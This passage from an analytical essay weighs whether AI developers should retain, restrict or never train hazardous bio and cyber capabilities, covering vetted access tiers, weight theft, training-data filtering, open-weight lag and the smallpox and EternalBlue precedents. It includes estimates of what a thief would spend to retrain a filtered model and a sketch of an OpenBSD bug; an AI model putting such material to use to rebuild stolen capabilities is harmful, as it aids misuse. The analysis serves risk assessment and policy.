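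Shared causes can also make the 3% too low. A developer might estimate that an intruder has a 10% chance of getting through each of two security layers, and multiply the two chances to get 1%. If one administrator's password opens both layers, the true chance could be close to 10%. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model neglects this kind of correlation between the stages of an attack.

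How widely stolen weights spread may also depend on who steals them. A developer with poor security is more likely to lose its weights to criminals, who may sell them widely, while one with excellent security would probably lose them only to a state. Multiplying the average chance of theft by the average number of recipients can therefore understate the danger from developers with poor security.

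### A tier that keeps growing

The worked example holds the privileged tier at a fixed size, but developers have commercial and scientific reasons to admit more users. At the launch of Mythos 5, Anthropic said it planned to expand access steadily. Toh and Jain assume in their model that a developer's control weakens as access widens. They also accept that tiers make leaks less frequent but do not eliminate them.

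Suppose the example's tier has 100 organisations, and each new one adds the same risk of a compromised account. With 1,000 organisations, compromised accounts would give the capability to about 5 people a year, up from 0.5 with 100. With 3,800, they would give it to 19, as many people as redaction keeps from getting it. The number of people involved is also higher than the number of organisations. During the June suspension, National Law Review warned companies that their staff could be using a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools and automated agents that send it requests.

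A larger tier will also admit some of the would-be misusers. If 100 of the 1,000 qualify for accounts and a fifth of those get what they want, another 20 people a year will succeed, as many as would have got past the safeguards on a public full model. Wybitul suggests that an early system could grant access to high-risk subjects based on an organisational email address and confirmation from the organisation. A large university could then qualify thousands of people without anyone checking their intentions.

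Growth in the number of vetted users could also weaken redaction's advantage over safeguards, because redaction gives more people a reason to apply. When a classifier blocks a harmless biology question, the developer can adjust the classifier for all users. But a scientist who needs knowledge missing from a redacted model has to supply the material or apply to use the full model. As the developer removes more of the knowledge that users need, it will get more applications, and each approval adds another account to guard.

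## How does guarding a retained model compare with never training the capability?

A developer that never trains a hazardous capability has no model with that capability to steal and no privileged tier to defend. It doesn't have to vet laboratories or worry about who is using their accounts. Its own mistakes also matter less. When Anthropic's biology classifiers failed to run on its contractor platforms for eleven months, contractors could access models with their biology knowledge intact. The same mistake with a model that had never learned advanced virology would have exposed much less.

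Never training a capability gives longer-lasting protection than guarding a model that has it. A retained model is safe only while the developer's defences hold, and they must hold until the developer deletes the last copy. If someone steals a filtered model five years after its release, it will still lack the knowledge that was filtered out of its training data.

A developer that filters a capability out of training still has to guard the model's weights, which are valuable to competitors and give a thief most of what they need to rebuild the capability.

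### What a thief would have to rebuild

A thief can use the capability in a stolen retained model immediately, but would have to add it to a filtered model through extra training, which requires text, computing power and people who can tell whether the training has worked.

The text needed to train the missing capability is often easy to find. Roland and colleagues took the virology papers for their experiments from Europe PMC, a public repository of life-science research, and a thief could use the same source. Unpublished results and practical laboratory knowledge would be much harder to get.

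The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training, which allows a rough estimate of a thief's computing cost. If a thief had to train on the same share of text for a model that cost $200 million, about what RAND cites for Gemini Ultra, the bill would be around $17 million. The real figure could be much lower, because the filter removed much harmless biology that a thief could skip. A state could easily afford this and a rich criminal group might, but a lone user could not.

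This cost will probably fall. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), reports that better methods halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, $17 million would fall to about $2 million in two years. The trend describes training language models in general, so it may not apply exactly to adding one subject to a finished model.

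Training techniques can leak too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a developer can keep weights on a few secure servers, but its training techniques are spread across code, documents and employees' memories. An employee can give one away in a conversation. A developer that never trained the capability could therefore still leak the know-how that makes it cheaper to build.

A thief who retrains a model also has to test it, because the model may write fluently about virology and still be wrong. The developer of a retained model has already done much of this testing and often publishes the results, so the thief knows what the model can do before stealing it.

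Filtering also produces a collection of hazardous documents, which a developer that never intends to train a full model has no reason to keep. Deleting the collection helps less if the documents came from the public internet, because someone else could filter the same text again. O'Brien and colleagues have published their code, and they ran their whole filter in about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or some 2,900 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, repeating the run would cost less than $9,000. Deletion matters more for documents that are no longer online or that the developer obtained privately.

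### Skills that come with general ability

A developer can leave a capability out only if it can identify the training that produces it. Identifying that training is much harder for hacking than for virology. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit software flaws. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work independently, and write that the same improvements made the model better at fixing flaws.

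One of the model's discoveries, a bug that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, shows why this is plausible. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the stretches still missing. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported stretch was valid, but not the start. An attacker could choose a starting number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, making two comparisons true that should never both be true. OpenBSD then deleted the only entry on its list, tried to add another after it, and crashed.

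To find the bug, the model needed to understand network connections, lists and the limits of computer arithmetic. Programmers learn all of these to write working software, so filtering them out of the training data would ruin the model's ability to program. The bug was also unknown until the model found it, so no training document could have described it.

The model's training text probably included many public articles on software flaws, and Carlini and colleagues don't claim otherwise. A model trained without those articles might be worse at turning a bug into an attack, but nobody has published that experiment on a frontier model. For now, the claim that the skill came from general improvements is Anthropic's interpretation of its own training.

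The change was abrupt. Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of Firefox vulnerabilities into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview, released two months later, did so 181 times. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, examined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and also concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development.

Chris Meserole, who leads an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, thinks the models' hacking ability should not have surprised anyone. He told a congressional subcommittee that it followed a long trend (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). In 2025, for example, researchers used general-purpose models to find 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. The two accounts disagree about how large the jump was, but both describe hacking ability that appeared in general-purpose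 models.

Virology depends more on particular facts. A model can't work out by reasoning alone which changes researchers observed in a virus after a certain experiment. A filter can remove most of the papers that contain those facts, as it did in *Deep Ignorance*. But virology also requires general skills, such as planning experiments and interpreting data, which a model would still learn from the remaining data.

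Roland and colleagues' method separated cybersecurity about as well as virology, but they tested only how well their models predicted the text of cybersecurity papers. A model can be poor at that and still be good at finding mistakes in code.

A developer can decline to add specialised hacking skill. OpenAI could have skipped the extra training that produced GPT-6 Cyber, but it would still have had GPT-6 Astra, which has considerable cyber ability. To avoid general cyber ability too, a developer would probably have to stop making its models better at programming, which is one of the main things its customers pay for.

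### How soon others catch up

If one developer decides not to train a capability, it stays scarce only until someone else trains it. The most worrying case is an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. In 2026, several groups estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier cover different abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months since January 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI compares the gap in scores to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cybersecurity alone, a later Epoch analysis by Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on that measure. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported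 the same range in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated attacks against whole computer networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Open-weight models had lagged by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

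| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, averaged since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, short tasks and simulated network attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, combined index | 6 to 7 months |

More recent estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in general capability range from about three to six months. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026), Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the work as partly advocacy. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put two leading open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo, 93 and 177 days behind the frontier, respectively.

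None of these estimates measures capability in dangerous biology. AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities, and says they do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The developer of an open-weight model may also filter hazardous biology from the training data, in which case the model could match frontier models at programming but lack knowledge of virology.

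People can't necessarily run a model they can download. Tom's Hardware reports that the weights of Kimi K3 are about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's configuration for running it needs at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored noticeably lower. For criminals who lack such hardware and don't rent computing power, the effective lag is longer than four months.

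The four-month lag might also grow if frontier developers held back, because some open-weight developers seem to improve their models by distilling closed ones. If no frontier developer had trained a capability, others would have no model to distill it from.

For cybersecurity, though, a single company that abstains probably delays the capability by only months. The same short lag limits how long a thief would benefit from a stolen cyber model. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare for defenders who have access to the strongest closed models. Without that access, defenders lose most of the benefit of a few months' warning.

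### What vetted users and developers lose

Vetted users lose the most if a developer never trains the capability. Network defenders would have no model that can search old software for serious flaws, and Carlini and colleagues' results suggest that this is a large loss. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old bug. Biologists would lose help with virology that overlaps with weapons research, including some vaccine work.

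The developer may also lose a way to test its safeguards. A classifier meant to catch hazardous answers needs realistic examples of them, and a model without the knowledge can't write good ones. The developer also can't easily tell how much a filter removed without an unfiltered model for comparison. A small unfiltered model can help with both problems at less risk, but its answers may not be similar enough to a frontier model's.

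### The smallpox stocks

Governments faced a similar choice over the smallpox virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or handed them over. By the mid-1980s, only the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a laboratory in Moscow had permission to keep the virus. The Moscow collection later moved to the Vector research centre in Siberia. Governments already knew that stored virus could escape, because in 1978 a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England had died of smallpox after catching a strain that a laboratory in her building was studying.

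WHO's advisers wanted the two remaining stocks of smallpox virus destroyed by the end of 1993. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states make decisions, moved the date to June 30, 1999. In 1999 it allowed the two laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it extended that permission without setting a new date so that research could continue. Both laboratories still had their stocks twenty years later.

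Supporters of keeping the smallpox virus argued that scientists needed it to prepare for an outbreak from a hidden or forgotten stock. The US Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) concluded that the strongest reason to keep it long term was to develop antiviral drugs and new vaccines. Opponents thought that the risk of an escape outweighed this benefit, and that related viruses could often be used instead. The approval of the first smallpox drug in 2018 gave them some support, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on evidence of effectiveness from animals infected with closely related viruses.

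Scientists can now make viruses like smallpox from published information. *Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments* (Noyce, Lederman and Evans, 2018) describes building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Destroying the official smallpox stocks would therefore no longer guarantee that the virus was gone for good. Similarly, deleting a retained model doesn't stop others from training an equivalent, although they would need time, money and skill.

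The official count of two locations was also wrong. On July 1, 2014, staff clearing a storage room in an FDA laboratory near Washington found six vials labelled as smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s. CDC tests showed that virus from two of the vials could still grow. The vials had been outside the approved system for decades, in a country that ran one of the two approved repositories. A developer that promises to delete a model faces the same difficulty in accounting for every copy, including backups, researchers' snapshots and testers' versions.

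A retained model differs from the stored smallpox virus in how people use it. A few specialists study the virus inside two high-security laboratories, and WHO inspects both. A retained model may answer thousands of requests a day from customers in many places. This gives it far more immediate value than the virus but also exposes it to compromised accounts, a risk the virus stocks don't face.

The World Health Assembly could decide what to do with smallpox stocks on behalf of nearly every government, and only two countries had official stocks. No comparable body decides which companies may keep a dangerous model, and a company that deletes its model can't count on its competitors to do the same. Smallpox virus also causes disease by itself once it infects someone, whereas a person with a stolen model still has to carry out an attack.

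### EternalBlue

EternalBlue is a closer comparison to a retained cyber model. This leaked tool, which WannaCry used, exploits a flaw in Microsoft Windows' network file sharing. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has never publicly confirmed that it wrote EternalBlue. The Washington Post reported in May 2017, citing former officials, that the agency had used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

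On March 14, 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online a month later, and on May 12 the WannaCry attack used it to spread between computers without the fix. WannaCry encrypted the files on hundreds of thousands of machines in about 150 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) found that the attack disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. Hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

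By most accounts, an agency with far more experience of keeping secrets than any AI company lost control of a dangerous tool. The damage fell mainly on people who had no say in whether the agency kept it. The attack came only 28 days after the leak, so a developer that loses a model may have little time to warn anyone.

However, the NSA could have told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier, and EternalBlue would then have stopped working on the machines of customers who installed the fix. The developer of a biology model has no such option. A retained cyber model falls somewhere between these cases. Its users can report the flaws it finds, which protects everyone, but the model can still find others.

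If the NSA had never written its EternalBlue exploit, the underlying flaw would still have been in Windows for someone else to discover. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of more than 200 secret exploits, estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. At that rate, an agency could expect most of its exploits to stay secret for years. Open-weight developers seem to be catching up with frontier cyber models in months, which weakens the case for never training such a model but also makes it less useful to keep one for long.

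EternalBlue ran on an ordinary computer, so more people could use it than could run a leaked frontier model. But EternalBlue attacked one flaw in one product, while someone with a leaked model could keep using it to write new exploits.

### Which capabilities suit which choice

Never training a capability makes most sense when a filter can find the relevant text, few legitimate users need the capability, and the danger would last for decades. Some specialised virology meets these conditions. The case is stronger if other developers also leave the knowledge out and the developer is unlikely to be able to stop a state from stealing its weights. A retained model would then be one of the few places from which an attacker could steal the capability.

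Keeping a full model makes more sense than never training the capability when the skill comes with general ability, others will soon have it, and vetted users can turn their access into lasting protection. Finding software flaws meets these conditions, as long as engineers fix the flaws quickly. The developer must also be able to protect the model for as long as it is well ahead of models anyone can download.

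Many subjects fall between these cases. General molecular biology is useful to many scientists but also supports dangerous work. Jerry Wei's objection that filtering it would sacrifice too much is strongest here. A developer might leave out the narrowest and most hazardous part, such as methods for making viruses spread more easily, and rely on safeguards for the rest.

### Keeping a full model for less time

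Another option is for a developer to train only the filtered model and store the removed documents offline. If an epidemic or another emergency made the full capability valuable enough, the developer could then train a copy of the model on those documents, as in the branching design. If the original training run had taken three months, training on an extra 8% of text would take about a week, plus time for post-training and safety tests.

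Keeping a full model for only a few months at a time could reduce the risk of theft considerably. At a steady theft rate of 3% a year, a model that exists for three months has about a 0.8% chance of being stolen. A developer that had a full model for three months every year for ten years would have about a 7% chance of having one stolen, compared with 26% if it always had one. These figures assume that thieves don't plan around the schedule. An intruder already inside the developer's network could wait for the training to finish. The developer would also have to guard the stored documents throughout.

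A small adapter would be quicker to train than a whole second model. Roland and colleagues caution that adapters may not be able to learn as much as a model does in its original training, so an adapter might suit a narrow question about one virus better than a broad subject. The developer should rehearse the process on a harmless subject to find out before an emergency whether the method works.

For cybersecurity, a developer could keep outsiders away from the full model and share only its findings. Before Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to partners, for example, Carlini and colleagues, a small team of employees, ran the model on widely used software and reported what it found to the software's maintainers. This approach removes the risk from vetted accounts, and everyone still benefits from the fixes.

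It also creates a bottleneck. Professional reviewers had to check each report before Anthropic sent it, and when Carlini and colleagues published their account, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. Outside defenders could have helped check and fix more of them. The list of unfixed findings is itself dangerous, so a developer that deletes the model after such a project still has to protect the list until engineers have dealt with it.

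Deletion works only if it reaches every copy. A developer can prepare by encrypting the weights wherever it stores them and keeping a careful record of the keys. Destroying the keys then makes even a forgotten backup unreadable, but it doesn't help with a copy that someone saved without encryption or that a thief has already decrypted.

The developer also has to meet its deadline for deleting the model. The smallpox stocks outlasted three target dates because there was always more research to do, and customers who depend on a retained model will have similar reasons to ask for another year. After WannaCry, the US government adopted a partial solution to this problem for software flaws. Its *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2017) requires officials to reconsider every year whether to keep withholding a flaw from the company that could fix it. A developer could likewise review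 a retained model every year and delete it unless someone outside the team that sells access agrees to keep it.
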